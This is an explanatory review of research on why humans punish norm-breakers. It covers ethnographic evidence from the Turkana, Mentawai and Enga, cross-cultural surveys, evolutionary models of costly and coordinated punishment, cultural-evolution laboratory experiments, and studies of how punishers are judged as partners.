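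In shorter variations on the story, which appear in the appendix to Mathew's paper, participants usually called it wrong if Losike beat the coward without telling his age-mates. They also usually called it wrong if a different age group stepped in after the coward's own group had refused to act. Whether Losike had been on the raid himself made no detectable difference. So the Turkana accept punishment by people whom the coward never endangered if the right group decides on it together, but a third party who punished alone, as in laboratory experiments, would be committing an offence.

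Disapproval of people like Etabo could solve the second-order free rider problem, since a man who leaves the beating to others risks losing help and marriage partners. But Mathew found no reported case of anyone sanctioning a man for failing to punish. She suggests that clear cases may be rare or hard to detect, or that subtler consequences may be enough to make men take part. The stories were also hypothetical, so the doubts that Pedersen and his colleagues raised about imagined anger apply here too.

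Critics of the raiding study have a different objection. They argue that a coward endangers the men beside him, so the raiders who punish him are victims protecting themselves. This is right about some of the punishers. But in a party of 300, one man's absence hardly affects the others' chances, and a raider who thought only of his own safety would let someone else punish the coward and make an enemy of him. The raiding evidence shows that people can enforce a demanding norm together among hundreds of men who barely know each other. It is weaker evidence that the enforcers had no stake.

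The Turkana may not be typical. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, in the most common form of small-scale warfare, a surprise attack by a few warriors, nobody compels men to join and they can drop out beforehand. The Turkana need several hundred men to stay in a fight, which may be why they have a norm that many other societies lack.

### What 131 ethnographies record

In *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, Garfield, Ringen and colleagues (2023) searched ethnographies of 131 largely non-industrial societies, one per society, for five kinds of offence: adultery, rape, and breaches of norms about religion, food and courage in war. For each offence, they recorded whether the text mentioned a punishment to the offender's reputation, property or body, or execution, and they accepted a single paragraph as evidence. Two-thirds of the ethnographies mentioned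 at least one punishment.

| Punishment | Societies with evidence of it | Offences for which it stood out | Societies where it was more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 38% | Adultery | Those that relied more on hunting (moderate association) |
| Material, such as fines | 35% | Food offences and rape, slightly | Those that stored food |
| Execution | 34% | None clearly | Stratified ones (moderate association) |
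| Reputational | 25% | Cowardice in war | Egalitarian ones and those that did not store food |

Garfield and colleagues found that reputational punishment was less common in larger, stratified societies. They had expected the opposite, since a bad reputation might do more harm there. They connect the finding to partner choice among people who depend on daily food sharing. The link between fines and stored food makes sense because a group can fine only people who have something to hand over. The moderate associations are tentative, because the researchers classed a result as moderate when an 80% interval excluded zero.

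The percentages probably understate how common punishment is. Longer books contained more evidence of every type, so some gaps in the evidence exist only because the ethnographer wrote less. Gossip is especially easy to miss because people hide it from outsiders. Cowardice in war appeared in only 7% of the ethnographies, so the pattern for that offence is based on nine societies.

Garfield and colleagues take their results to contradict the claim that punishment is rare in small societies without central authority. They do show that fines, beatings and killings are far from rare. But they did not record who did the punishing or what the punishers risked or gave up, and their definition covers punishment by a jealous husband as well as by a village court. In one of their examples, from Tikopia in the Solomon Islands, people thought it right for the wronged spouse to respond to adultery, perhaps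 with help from kin, and there was no general public reaction. In another, from an isolated Balinese village, people who married outside the village had to leave for good. The Tikopia case is second-party punishment and the Balinese case is collective, but both could count equally as evidence of punishment.

### Whether people punish alone

Nicolas Baumard in 2010 and Francesco Guala in 2012 argued that anthropologists had found hardly any cases of individuals punishing others at a personal loss, as players do in the games. Guala, a philosopher of economics, accepts that the games measure something real about people's motives. He objects to researchers assuming that these motives hold real communities together, a claim that needs field evidence. He argues that people in the field rely on responses that demand little of the punisher, such as ridicule and avoidance, or on institutions that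 coordinate punishment and spread its burden.

In *Punishment is not a group adaptation*, Baumard (2011) explains cooperation mainly by partner choice, and argues that when people do punish, they want to restore fairness between the parties, not to support cooperation in the group. Someone restoring fairness should take back roughly what the offender took, while someone deterring cheats should take more, because some cheats are never caught. The Enga magistrates who ordered only enough compensation to cover the victim's loss fit this account well. The supporters who then paid more than the court had ordered fit it less well, as many of them seem to have been paying to keep the peace.

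Some norms may not need third parties to enforce them. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* (2026) discusses a model by the economist Herbert Gintis in which people respect each other's possessions because owners fight harder to keep them than intruders fight to take them.

One reply to the sceptics is that the threat of punishment can deter people without being carried out. If everyone expects a beating for cowardice, cowardice and beatings will both be rare, and an anthropologist who stays for a year may see neither. This is a fair point about the Turkana, but it doesn't explain the Mentawai evidence. Singh and Garfield documented 444 transgressions that no threat had deterred, and third parties still left punishment to the victims. Defenders of third-party punishment would have to argue that the Mentawai are unusual, or that these offences, unlike cowardice in war, did not harm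 enough people to provoke a wider response.

Christopher Boehm, an anthropologist who surveyed ethnographies of foraging peoples, argues that foragers stay equal because the rest of the group combines against any man who tries to dominate it. They criticise and mock him, then ignore his orders, then shun or desert him. If he goes on bullying or killing people, they may kill him. Boehm reports that a group would sometimes have one of the man's own close relatives do it, so that no other family had cause for revenge. Building on this work, the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposes that such killings, repeated over many generations, removed the most aggressive men and made humans tamer.

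Boehm's cases show that people without chiefs or courts can punish by killing. They don't refute Guala, whose skepticism is about punishment by individuals who act without coordination and bear the burden themselves. The killers in Boehm's cases have the group's backing and a strong interest in the outcome, because a man who bullies one family may later bully theirs. Wiessner observes that this kind of punishment removes dangerous people but doesn't turn anyone into a cooperator.

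Collective punishment and mediation can be parts of one procedure. Among the Comanche of the North American plains, the men responsible for keeping order during activities such as buffalo hunts would whip unruly youths, break their guns and kill their horses to protect the hunt. If a youth showed remorse, the same men gave him new horses and weapons so that he could hunt for the group again.

*Human and nonhuman norms* (2024) notes considerable disagreement about how much people punish at their own expense outside economic games, and why. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since Guala uses "punishment" differently from Garfield and colleagues. The sceptics have the stronger case about people who punish alone, but communities that punish together are much easier to find.

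### How much this says about the distant past

Until about 12,000 years ago, people lived by foraging. Turkana herding and Enga pig-keeping are recent by comparison. *When marital institutions break down* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2021) reports that the sweet potato, which feeds the Enga and their pigs, arrived only about 400 years ago. Mobile foragers such as the Hadza and the Ju/'hoansi are a closer match to early foragers, but the evidence of third-party punishment is thinnest for them. The match is also imperfect, because today's foragers mostly live on land that farmers did not want, while some earlier ones lived on richer land and may have formed larger, more settled groups that were harder to leave.

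Contact with states has changed all of these societies. Papua New Guinea set up the Enga village courts in 1984, drawing on older forms of public settlement. Before then, families sometimes cut the hamstrings of their own most dangerous members. The Turkana institution that punishes cowards has also changed. *From Raiders to Rustlers* describes how colonial rule, markets and firearms altered the organisation of age groups and generations, and produced a permanent class of raiders who now cause much of the violence among the Turkana.

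States could either discourage or encourage punishment. A government that prosecutes killing and feuding makes it dangerous for villagers to execute a bully, so ethnographers may have seen less severe punishment than their subjects' ancestors practised. But mediation is easier when a government pays magistrates, so ethnographers may also have seen more of it. We can't measure either bias from the cases alone.

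Garfield and colleagues found that how closely societies are related explains only a small part of the variation in how they punish, an estimated 4% for reputational punishment and 17% for material punishment. Punishments seem to change quickly with local conditions, so no living society's way of enforcing norms is likely to date from the Pleistocene.

Present-day small-scale societies are a safer guide to the abilities of earlier people than to their institutions. People in nearly all these societies talk about offenders, withhold help from them and, when someone is dangerous enough, can agree to act together. None of these responses requires farming, money or a state. A theory of how punishment evolved therefore needs most to explain how groups came to act together and how the burden on each member became small enough to accept. It has less need to explain individuals who punish alone among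 strangers, because ethnographers hardly ever observe them.

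## How costly punishment could evolve and persist

Even when a group shares the burden of punishing, evolutionary theorists have to explain why people who avoid punishing don't gradually replace those who punish.

The replacement could happen through genetic or cultural evolution. In genetic evolution, people inherit a disposition, such as a quick temper about cheats, and it spreads if those who have it leave more children. In cultural evolution, people learn a practice from others, and it spreads if learners prefer to copy those who follow it. The arithmetic is much the same, but the two processes differ in speed and in how migration affects them. A woman who marries into another village passes on her genes there, but she may drop her old customs within a year.

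The standard explanations of cooperation don't fully explain it in large groups. People help relatives and return favours, but Henrich and Boyd (2001) note in *Why People Punish Defectors* that models of reciprocity predict almost no cooperation in groups much larger than ten unless the members are close kin. Reputation has a similar limit. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* points out that keeping track of everybody's conduct takes more effort as the group grows.

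### Contributors, defectors and punishers

Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, work with three kinds of people. Contributors pay into a common project, defectors pay nothing, and punishers pay in and also punish defectors. Everyone receives the same benefit, *B*, from the project, and the group is large enough that one person's contribution barely changes it. If *x* is the share of punishers in the group and *y* the share of defectors, the payoffs are:

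- Contributor: *B* − *c*
- Defector: *B* − *p* × *x*
- Punisher: *B* − *c* − *k* × *y*

Here *c* is the cost of contributing. A defector's loss from being punished rises with the number of punishers, up to *p*, and a punisher's loss from punishing rises with the number of defectors, up to *k*. The table shows payoffs for *c* = 0.2, *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, leaving out *B* because it is the same for all three.

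| Make-up of the group | Contributor | Defector | Punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone defects, hardly anyone punishes | −0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 50% defect, 20% punish | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.30 |
| 2% defect, 50% punish | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.204 |

A defector gains 0.2 by not contributing and loses 0.8 × *x* to punishment, where *x* is the share of punishers, so defecting is worse than contributing once *x* exceeds 0.25. A lone punisher among defectors does worst, because she loses by contributing and loses again by punishing everyone she meets. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers do better than defectors only when they make up more than 40%, so it is hard to see how punishment could get started.

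Costly punishment looks much easier to maintain than to establish. When 2% of individuals defect, a punisher's payoff is only 0.004 lower than that of a contributor who never punishes. Where nobody punishes, the gap between contributors and defectors is 50 times as large.

But a disadvantage of 0.004 adds up. Suppose it means that punishers' numbers grow 0.4% more slowly than contributors' in each generation, and that mistakes and newcomers keep defectors at 2%. A group that starts with 90% punishers and 8% contributors then takes about 870 generations to drop to 25% punishers. That is about 22,000 years for genes, at 25 years per generation, but only about 870 years for a custom that people reconsider every year. Meanwhile, nearly everyone keeps contributing, and the group looks healthy. Once punishers fall below 25%, defectors do better than contributors and multiply, which increases punishers'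 disadvantage. By the time half the group defects, that disadvantage is 0.1, 25 times what it was at the start, and the remaining punishers disappear quickly.

Even a weak force can prevent this if it outweighs 0.004. For example, punishers may gain in reputation, which the basic model leaves out. They may also recover their losses if the people they punish start to contribute. Henrich and Boyd report that punishment can spread when punishers recover their losses, but only to a modest share of the population, because second-order free riders then do better. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* is more hopeful, arguing that a modest amount of punishment can induce a great deal of cooperation.

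### Copying the majority

Henrich and Boyd try to explain why costly punishment persists by looking at how people learn. They assume that people tend to copy whoever is doing well and also, to some extent, whatever most others do, which is called conformist learning. Copying the successful slowly removes punishers, but conformist learning protects them if they are the majority.

If *q* is the share of people who follow a practice, each round of learning changes it by

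*q*(1 − *q*) × [(1 − *a*) × *D* + *a* × (2*q* − 1)].

*D* is the practice's payoff advantage, scaled from −1 to 1, and *a* is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. The last term is close to +*a* when almost everyone follows the practice, which pushes the share of followers up, and close to −*a* when almost nobody does, which pushes it down.

Without punishment, *D* for contributing is −1, so contributing survives only if *a* is above 0.5. Henrich and Boyd consider this implausible, because no useful novelty could ever spread in a society that conformist. Punishing can persist with much less conformity. If nearly everyone contributes and punishes, punishers lose something only when somebody defects by mistake. The *a* they need is roughly the rate of mistakes, *e*, times the punisher's loss divided by the target's loss. If people err 2% of the time and punishers lose a quarter of what their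 targets lose, an *a* of about 0.005 is enough.

Conformity might be weaker than that, so Henrich and Boyd also let people punish those who failed to punish a defector, then those who failed to punish the non-punishers, and so on for a limited number of stages. People have reason to punish at each further stage only if somebody erred at the stage before, so the required conformity is multiplied each time by *N* × *e*, the group size times the error rate. In a group of 20 with the figures above, it falls from 0.005 to 0.002 and then to 0.0008. However weak conformity is, it outweighs the cost of punishing at some stage. Anyone who fails to punish at the stage below is then punished, which makes punishing worthwhile there too, and so on down to the original contribution. Earlier theorists had needed an infinite series of such stages, which Henrich and Boyd thought "seems like a mathematical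 trick".

Henrich and Boyd's derivation requires the mistake rate, *e*, to be below 1/*N*, where *N* is the group size. With 2% mistakes, it covers groups of fewer than 50 people. Modest migration does little harm, since newcomers also tend to copy the majority. Conformity works against punishers when they are rare. Henrich and Boyd acknowledge that a group where nobody contributes or punishes is just as stable as one where everybody does.

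The higher stages are also hard to find in real life, even among the Turkana, where Mathew found no reported case of anyone sanctioning a man for failing to punish. It is also unclear how people would learn these stages by copying. Punishment is rare where nearly everyone cooperates, and punishment of non-punishers is rarer still. A young person can't copy what the majority does in a situation she has never seen, so she would have to go by what people say they would do.

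### Cooperation "or anything else"

The benefit *B* does not affect any of these comparisons, because defectors receive it as much as contributors do. Whether someone gains by breaking the rule depends only on *p* × *x* and *c*, even if *B* is zero or negative.

In a hypothetical village, every household must burn a fifth of its harvest each autumn, which benefits nobody. A household that refuses saves 0.2 of its harvest, but loses 0.72 if 90% of households punish refusal. Every household would be better off without the rule, but none can profit by breaking it alone, so they all burn grain. If the villagers also punish anyone who fails to punish a refuser, nobody gains by ceasing to punish either.

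In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) proved that punishment can make any behaviour stable, however much it harms the individuals who do it and whether or not it helps the group. This happens when people follow a rule, punish those who break it, and punish those who fail to punish, provided the penalties are heavy enough. The experiment in which groups enforced contributions that made them poorer is a small laboratory example.

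*The Evolution of Norms* argues, conversely, that groups need general norms to keep behaviour stable, including norms under which A punishes B for what B did to C. If both results hold, third parties are needed to keep a norm in force, but their enforcement is no evidence that the norm is good. A visitor who sees villagers fiercely defend a rule learns that the rule is stable, but she would have to look at something else, such as the harvest, to learn whether it benefits the village.

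This result also complicates the standard story about why people punish. It explains why a group keeps its norms, but not why it has those norms rather than others. If most surviving norms are useful, some further process must have weeded out the ones that weren't.

### Competition between groups

Groups with useful rules may displace groups with useless ones. Henrich and Boyd describe several ways this can happen. A cooperative group may produce more food and so grow faster, or it may supply a larger army. Its neighbours may also notice that its members live better and copy them. Copying doesn't require anyone to die, so it may spread rules quickly. Although copying successful people makes punishers rarer within a group, copying between groups can spread punishment, because members of a group that punishes defectors are better off on average than members of one where nobody contributes.

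Boyd, Gintis and colleagues use competition of this kind to explain why punishment persists. Competition between groups is usually a weak force, particularly when groups are large, because large groups seldom differ much by chance and migration evens out any differences that arise. It is too weak to keep people contributing in a large group where contributors fall 0.2 behind defectors, but it may be strong enough to make up for the 0.004 that punishers lose when defectors are rare. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues conclude that both punishing and contributing can persist in large groups under conditions like those in which people lived for most of prehistory. The argument depends on punishers losing little once defectors are rare. If they lost 0.2 however few people defected, for instance because they had to keep watch all the time, competition between groups would be too weak to preserve punishing.

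Migration weakens the argument more for genes than for culture. Henrich and Boyd think that people have moved between groups too much for natural selection to keep them genetically distinct. Customs can stay distinct despite migration because newcomers conform or are punished until they do. In *Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, Bowles and Gintis nevertheless explore the hypothesis that many people have an inherited predisposition to punish those who break norms that benefit the group, even when punishing lowers the punisher's fitness relative to others in the group.

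Henrich and Boyd suggest that cultural evolution makes punishment common first, and genetic evolution follows. Once most groups punish, people who often forget to contribute or to punish suffer for it, so natural selection favours genes that make such lapses rarer. On this account, an inborn readiness to uphold norms would be an adaptation to life among people who already enforced them. The exception is when conformity is strong (*a* above a third) and penalties are light. People then keep contributing out of conformity even though it leaves them worse off than the penalties would, and genes that make lapses more common can spread.

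None of this explains how the first group came to punish. Competition can spread the practice from one group to many others, but the first group presumably arrived at it by luck. Competition also favours whatever helps a group do better than its neighbours, even when it harms them, as when the Turkana norm against cowardice helps the Turkana take other people's cattle.

In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found experimentally that people punished defectors in their own group more when the group was competing with another, while punishment of cooperators did not change. This is consistent with the idea that punishment spread because it helped groups compete. But the increase came entirely from players in competing groups basing their punishment more closely on how much they expected others to punish. They may also have done this because punishing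 a free rider achieves little if nobody else joins in.

### Punishing only when enough others will

The punishers in the models so far punish every defector they meet, whatever others do. Few real people behave like this. Turkana age-mates, for example, establish that they agree before they punish. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) model punishers who wait for a quorum.

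In one model, people form groups of 18 that last for 25 rounds on average. Punishers first give up some of their payoff to signal that they are willing to punish. If enough others have signalled, they contribute and punish defectors. If not, they defect like everybody else and lose only what they gave up to signal. Non-punishers don't respond to the signal, but after being punished once, they contribute to avoid being punished again.

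The second new assumption is that punishing a defector costs less in total when more people do it together. A lone punisher bears a cost of *k*. When several punish together, each bears *k* divided by the square of their number, so four punishers bear a sixteenth of *k* each and a quarter in total. This is plausible for a beating, because one man can do little harm to four. It is less plausible for a boycott, because a retailer that drops a supplier for defying a court has to pay for a new one however many other firms do the same.

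Suppose that punishers act only if at least three others in their group will. With fewer than three others, a punisher signals her willingness to punish and gains nothing. With four or more, the punishment would happen without her, so she would do better not to take part. Her willingness makes the difference between cooperation and none only when there are exactly three others, and her share of the benefits over many rounds can then outweigh what she loses by punishing. If such groups are common enough, punishers do as well as non-punishers on average, and the two kinds coexist.

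Signaling a willingness to punish also deals with second-order free riders. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles added to their model people who contribute when they see enough signals but never punish. These people replaced the other non-punishers and left the share of punishers about the same. If punishers became rarer, more groups would need every punisher they had, and punishing would become advantageous again. But signaling must use enough resources to deter people who would signal and then not punish.

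Rare punishers can spread in this model if group members are slightly related. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set relatedness at 0.07, a rough estimate for foraging groups (full siblings have 0.5). Punishers who need one, two or three others to join them before they punish can then invade a population that has none if cooperation yields four times its cost, but not if it yields only twice its cost. They can also invade in groups of 72, and with lower relatedness, when the benefits are somewhat larger. When punishers wait for three others, four punishers in a group of 18 are enough to produce about two-thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher thresholds would bring.

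The model describes genetic evolution, since children inherit the strategies and the estimate of relatedness is genetic. It doesn't need lasting differences between groups, because the groups dissolve and new ones form from the whole population. Migration between groups therefore doesn't undermine it, but complete mixing would remove the slight relatedness that punishers who refuse to act alone need to spread when they are rare. Without relatedness, they can still persist once they are common.

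Unlike the punishers in the 1992 model, those in this model would have no reason to enforce a rule that harvests be burned, because their reward is a share of what cooperation produces and that rule produces nothing. This is reassuring only if nobody punishes non-punishers, because such punishment can keep a useless rule in place. The model also doesn't explain punishment by bystanders in the strict sense, since each of its punishers belongs to the group that the defector has cheated and benefits when he stops.

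### Opting out and paying in advance

Other models start from the fact that people can often refuse to take part in a joint project. A hunter may prefer to gather food, which earns him a little but doesn't depend on anyone else. *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation* (Fowler 2005) presents a simple model in which punishers can enter a population of contributors, defectors and non-participants, and always come to dominate it. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew 2007) explains how a similar model helps punishment get started. Punishers can take over a population of defectors only by chance, which may take a very long time. Non-participants remove this obstacle because staying out is better than joining when everyone defects.

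Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, used this set-up to compare two ways of punishing. Peer punishers fine defectors after the event, at their own expense. Pool punishers pay into a fund before the project starts, whether or not anyone defects, much as taxpayers fund a police force. In one simulation, five people meet at a time, contributing costs 1, and the group receives three times what its members put in. If everyone contributes, each earns 2. If everyone also pays 0.7 into the fund, each earns 1.3. Staying out earns 1, and if everyone defects, each earns nothing.

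People in the model copy whoever earns more, so defectors, who earn more than contributors, spread among them. Once everyone defects, people who stay out earn more and replace the defectors. Once nearly everyone stays out, two contributors who happen to meet earn 2 each, and contributing spreads again. Each cycle gives punishers a chance to establish themselves while defectors are few.

The outcome depends on whether punishers also fine people who contribute to the project but not to its enforcement. If they don't, peer punishers make up about 95% of a population of 100 in the long run, despite occasional collapses, and pool punishers are almost absent. If they do fine them, pool punishers take over completely, because they pay for enforcement beforehand and everyone can see who hasn't paid. With peer punishment, a person who would never punish looks like a punisher as long as nobody defects.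 Such people can therefore become common by chance, and then defectors return. A population of pool punishers avoids these collapses but earns 1.3 per person, compared with 2 for peer punishers with nobody to punish. In a laboratory version of the game by Arne Traulsen, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski (2012), players likewise moved towards pool punishment when they could fine those who didn't pay for it.

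Sigmund and colleagues' model of cultural evolution doesn't require competition between groups or a taste for fairness, and it has no migration because everyone belongs to one population. They find an exact solution for the limiting case where people always copy the more successful and hardly ever experiment. In that case, the long-run share of each strategy doesn't depend on how many people meet at a time. They compare the fund to arrangements for managing mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries, where some users hire an enforcer. The Enga magistrates are a partial example, because the state pays them.

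In Sigmund and colleagues' model, if participation is compulsory, the population ends up consisting entirely of defectors under either kind of punishment. The model therefore doesn't cover some of the most important public goods, such as defence against raids or a shared river, because people can't opt out of them. It also leaves out antisocial punishment and doesn't specify how people set up the fund or who keeps the enforcer honest. These gaps are serious because people have historically complained about enforcers who take the money and fine whom they like. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* treats opting out and group competition as two distinct routes to costly punishment, and a given society could have taken either or both.

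### Punishment over generations of students

Theorists can rarely observe costly punishment evolving. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) tried to observe its cultural evolution on a small scale, in sessions at the University of California, Davis, from 2009 to 2023. Ten students at a time formed a "generation" and played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, a player could contribute up to 50 cents, and the experimenters doubled the total and shared it equally.

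Players could also choose to punish, and each punisher took 10 cents from everyone who contributed less than a stated amount. If nine players gave 50 cents and one gave nothing, the nine netted 40 cents each and the defector netted 90. Four punishers would bring the defector down to 50 cents, which is what he would have earned by contributing, so it took at least four to make defecting unprofitable. Choosing to punish cost 0, 1, 2 or 5 cents a round, depending on the series. Players chose at the same time as they contributed, so they paid even if nobody defected. In this respect the game is closer to the punishment fund of Sigmund and colleagues than to the basic model, in which punishers pay nothing when there is nobody to punish.

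In the first experiment, with 720 students, each generation of players wrote advice that Baum read aloud to the next. In the second, with 830 students, players left no written advice but could come back for up to three sessions as "elders" and send messages marked as coming from someone with experience.

When punishing was free, most players did it almost from the start. When it cost 1 cent, punishment in all four lines of generations first declined to a low level, reaching zero in two lines, and then rose over several generations to between four and five punishers out of ten, close to the four needed to make defecting pointless. At 2 and 5 cents, punishment never became established, although one 5-cent line had about four punishers for three generations before falling back.

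| Cost of punishing per round | Average number of punishers out of ten, last three generations |
|---|---|
| Free | 8.2 |
| 1 cent | 4.2 |
| 2 cents | 1.0 |
| 5 cents | 2.6 |

In the first experiment, groups that paid 1 cent to punish earned more than groups that punished for free, because groups punished so heavily when it was free that the fines reduced their earnings. Groups in every condition earned less than they would have if everyone had contributed and exactly four had punished.

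The advice had a limited effect. Groups that received more advice to punish began with more punishers. In the second experiment, newcomers were no more likely to punish if one elder urged it than if none did, but the share who punished rose from 14% to 38% when two elders did. This fits the idea of a quorum, since advice from one elder may not convince newcomers that the rest will join in.

Baum and Richerson conclude that the evolution of punishment at low cost is probably repeatable. The evidence that punishment increased when it cost 1 cent is fairly good, because this happened in all four lines and with two methods of transmission. The evidence about the effect of cost is rougher. Punishment was more common at 5 cents than at 2, which a higher cost should not cause, so the difference probably reflects chance variation among a few lines. The researchers also extended the lines in the first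 experiment until the frequency of punishment looked stable, so the stopping point depended partly on their judgement.

The experiment also probably does not show rare punishers invading. Punishment did recover from zero, but among ten newly recruited students who had grown up in a society that punishes free riders. Even when earlier players' advice for and against punishing balanced out, about two players in ten punished in the first round. The models' populations of defectors include no such people. The students were also generous from the beginning, which left little room for cooperation to grow. Baum and Richerson expect that people from less cooperative societies might behave differently.

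Competition between groups was also absent. Within each group, players who contributed nothing while punishment was rare did best, though always by a small margin. Over 15 generations, that margin was too small to eliminate punishment. The basic model predicts this, because a disadvantage of a fraction of a percent takes hundreds of generations to matter, longer than any laboratory experiment can run.

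## What punishing reveals about the punisher, and what payment does to it

A good reputation could make up for the small disadvantage that punishers suffer once defectors are rare. Live Science's *The Evolution of Moral Outrage* gives an office example. One employee criticises another for going on Facebook at work, and a third concludes that the critic won't slack off if she gives him an important project. If she does, the project makes up for the awkward conversation he had with his colleague.

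Her conclusion makes sense only if slackers criticise slacking less often than other people do. Otherwise a hypocrite could earn the same trust, and the criticism would not be evidence that the critic isn't a slacker.

### Why cheats might punish less

A costly signal is an act whose cost makes it credible evidence of a hidden trait. The standard example is the peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to punishment. In its model, a Signaller sees someone behave selfishly towards a third person and decides whether to pay to punish the selfish person. A Chooser sees what the Signaller did and decides whether to take the Signaller as a partner. The Chooser can't tell directly whether a Signaller is trustworthy or exploitative. Trustworthy Signallers do best by cooperating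 when someone trusts them, perhaps because they expect to deal with the same people again, while exploitative Signallers do best by cheating.

A Signaller's loss from punishing is sometimes smaller than the gain from a partnership and sometimes larger, so Signallers who want a partner punish only when the loss is smaller. Choosers learn something from this only if that happens more often for trustworthy people, and Jordan and colleagues give two reasons to expect that it does. First, punishment protects other people from future harm, and those people, or a leader who wants cooperation, may reward the punisher. Someone who depends on lasting relationships benefits more from such rewards than someone who lives by cheating. Second, trustworthy people attract more partners, who can protect them from retaliation and join in the punishing.

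Suppose there are 100 trustworthy and 100 exploitative Signallers, and punishing takes little sacrifice for 40 of the trustworthy ones and 10 of the exploitative ones. A Chooser gains 10 from a trustworthy partner and loses 20 to an exploitative one.

| Whom the Chooser accepts | Trustworthy partners | Exploitative partners | Average result per partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 100 | −5 |
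| Only punishers | 40 | 10 | +4 |
| Only non-punishers | 60 | 90 | −8 |

The Chooser does best by accepting punishers and rejecting everyone else, which in turn makes it worth punishing whenever it is cheap.

Jordan and colleagues state the general condition as two ratios. Let *b* be the Chooser's expected gain from trustworthy Signallers (here half of 10, or 5) and *c* the expected loss to exploitative ones (half of 20, or 10). The loss from punishing must be small for trustworthy people more than *c*/*b* times as often as for exploitative ones. Here the ratio is 4 and the threshold is 2. The loss must also be large for exploitative people more than *b*/*c* times as often as for trustworthy ones, or Choosers would accept non-punishers too. Here the ratio is 1.5 and the threshold is 0.5. In simulations with these ratios, punishing spread when it was the only signal available.

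Signallers can lose their reputational reason to punish when a better signal is available. Suppose they can also pay to help someone, and helping is cheap for 80 of the trustworthy and 10 of the exploitative. If the costs of helping and punishing vary independently, 8 trustworthy and 9 exploitative Signallers will punish but not help, and a Chooser who accepts them loses about 6 on average. Another 48 trustworthy and 9 exploitative Signallers will help but not punish, and a Chooser who accepts them gains about 5 on average. Choosers should therefore look at who helps and ignore who punishes.

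### What happens when people can help instead

Jordan and colleagues tested these predictions online with about 1,200 pairs of people, each made up of a Signaller and a Chooser. In the first stage, some Signallers could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money. Others could share money with a stranger themselves, and a third group could do both, in separate games with different people. In the second stage, the Chooser decided how much of a sum of money to send to the Signaller. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the Signaller decided how much to return. Choosers could make the amount they sent depend on what the Signaller had done in the first stage, and Signallers knew this.

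| | Punishing, when it is the only option | Punishing, when helping is also possible | Helping, when it is the only option | Helping, when punishing is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signallers who did it | 41% | 30% | 81% | 82% |
| Extra share of the money that Choosers sent them | 16 points | 4 points | 39 points | 37 points |
| Extra share that they returned | 8 points | none | 25 points | 22 points |

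When punishing was the only option, Choosers were right to trust punishers more, though punishers returned a modest 8 points more than non-punishers. Once Signallers could also help, punishers were no more trustworthy than non-punishers, and Choosers gave them only a little more. Helping was a strong signal of trustworthiness whether or not punishing was possible.

Signallers could not retaliate in the second stage, so Choosers had no reason to send punishers more out of fear. In a further experiment, Jordan and colleagues replaced that stage for some participants with the ultimatum game, in which a reputation for retaliating does help. Choosers gave punishers only 3 points more in that game.

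The experiment did not vary how much punishing cost trustworthy and untrustworthy people. It relied on whatever inclinations participants had brought with them. It therefore supports the claim that punishers are more trustworthy better than it supports the explanation of why. Jordan and colleagues don't think that punishers consciously calculate, either. Anger may move them, and the habit may carry over to anonymous games. (Researchers have also run this design with language models as the players, and the section on how language models punish covers the results.)

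Helping was also the better signal in later experiments. Batistoni, Barclay and Raihani (2022), in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, found that people spent more on both punishing and helping when a potential partner would see it, but the increase was larger for helping. In *Why we don't always punish*, 82% of participants preferred partners who had compensated a victim over those who had responded in other ways. Bystanders who punished were still more popular partners than victims who punished, and bystanders who let an unfair offer stand lost more favour than victims who did the same. So punishing can look better than doing nothing, even if compensating the victim looks better than either. On this evidence, the Enga leader who helped a drunkard compensate his wife chose the response that would have improved his standing most.

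### Punishers whom people dislike

Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary argued in *The reputation of punishers* (2015) that a reputation for punishing can help or harm the punisher. They expected it to help mainly when people have no better way to show they are cooperative, or when others can't choose whom they deal with. The two predicted that people who can choose their partners and see directly who cooperates will prefer cooperators who don't punish.

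Participants also tend to judge punishers differently by type of game, thinking well of them in third-party games and badly of them in public goods games, as Li and Mifune (2023) noted in *Punishment in the public goods game is evaluated negatively*. They asked 240 Japanese students to read about a group in which three people contributed everything and one contributed nothing. One of the three then spent 500 yen to take 1,500 from the free rider. Students rated this punisher as less trustworthy, likeable and kind than the two contributors who did not punish, and were less willing to help the punisher carry luggage upstairs.

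Li and Mifune suspected that readers excused the free rider, who might have held back for fear that nobody else would contribute. In a second study, with 602 people, they therefore varied the order of moves, so that in one version the free rider already knew that the other three had contributed. Readers thought worse of that free rider but judged the punisher no differently.

The second study also made the punisher an outsider in every case, so a wish for revenge can't explain the dislike of punishers. Participants still rated punishers below non-punishers in the public goods game, but above them in a two-person prisoner's dilemma. Both differences were small, and the scenarios were imaginary. Li and Mifune could not explain the contrast, but suggest it may depend on whether the offence takes place in a group or between two individuals. If so, the reputational benefit of punishing is smallest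 in large groups, where theorists most need to explain punishment.

People's view of a punisher also depends on whether they approve of the punished act. In an experiment from *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy*, 528 Americans read about a man whom the police had penalised for protesting. The researchers varied whether participants were likely to agree with his protest. Participants who agreed with it saw the punisher as less legitimate and became less willing to obey the law.

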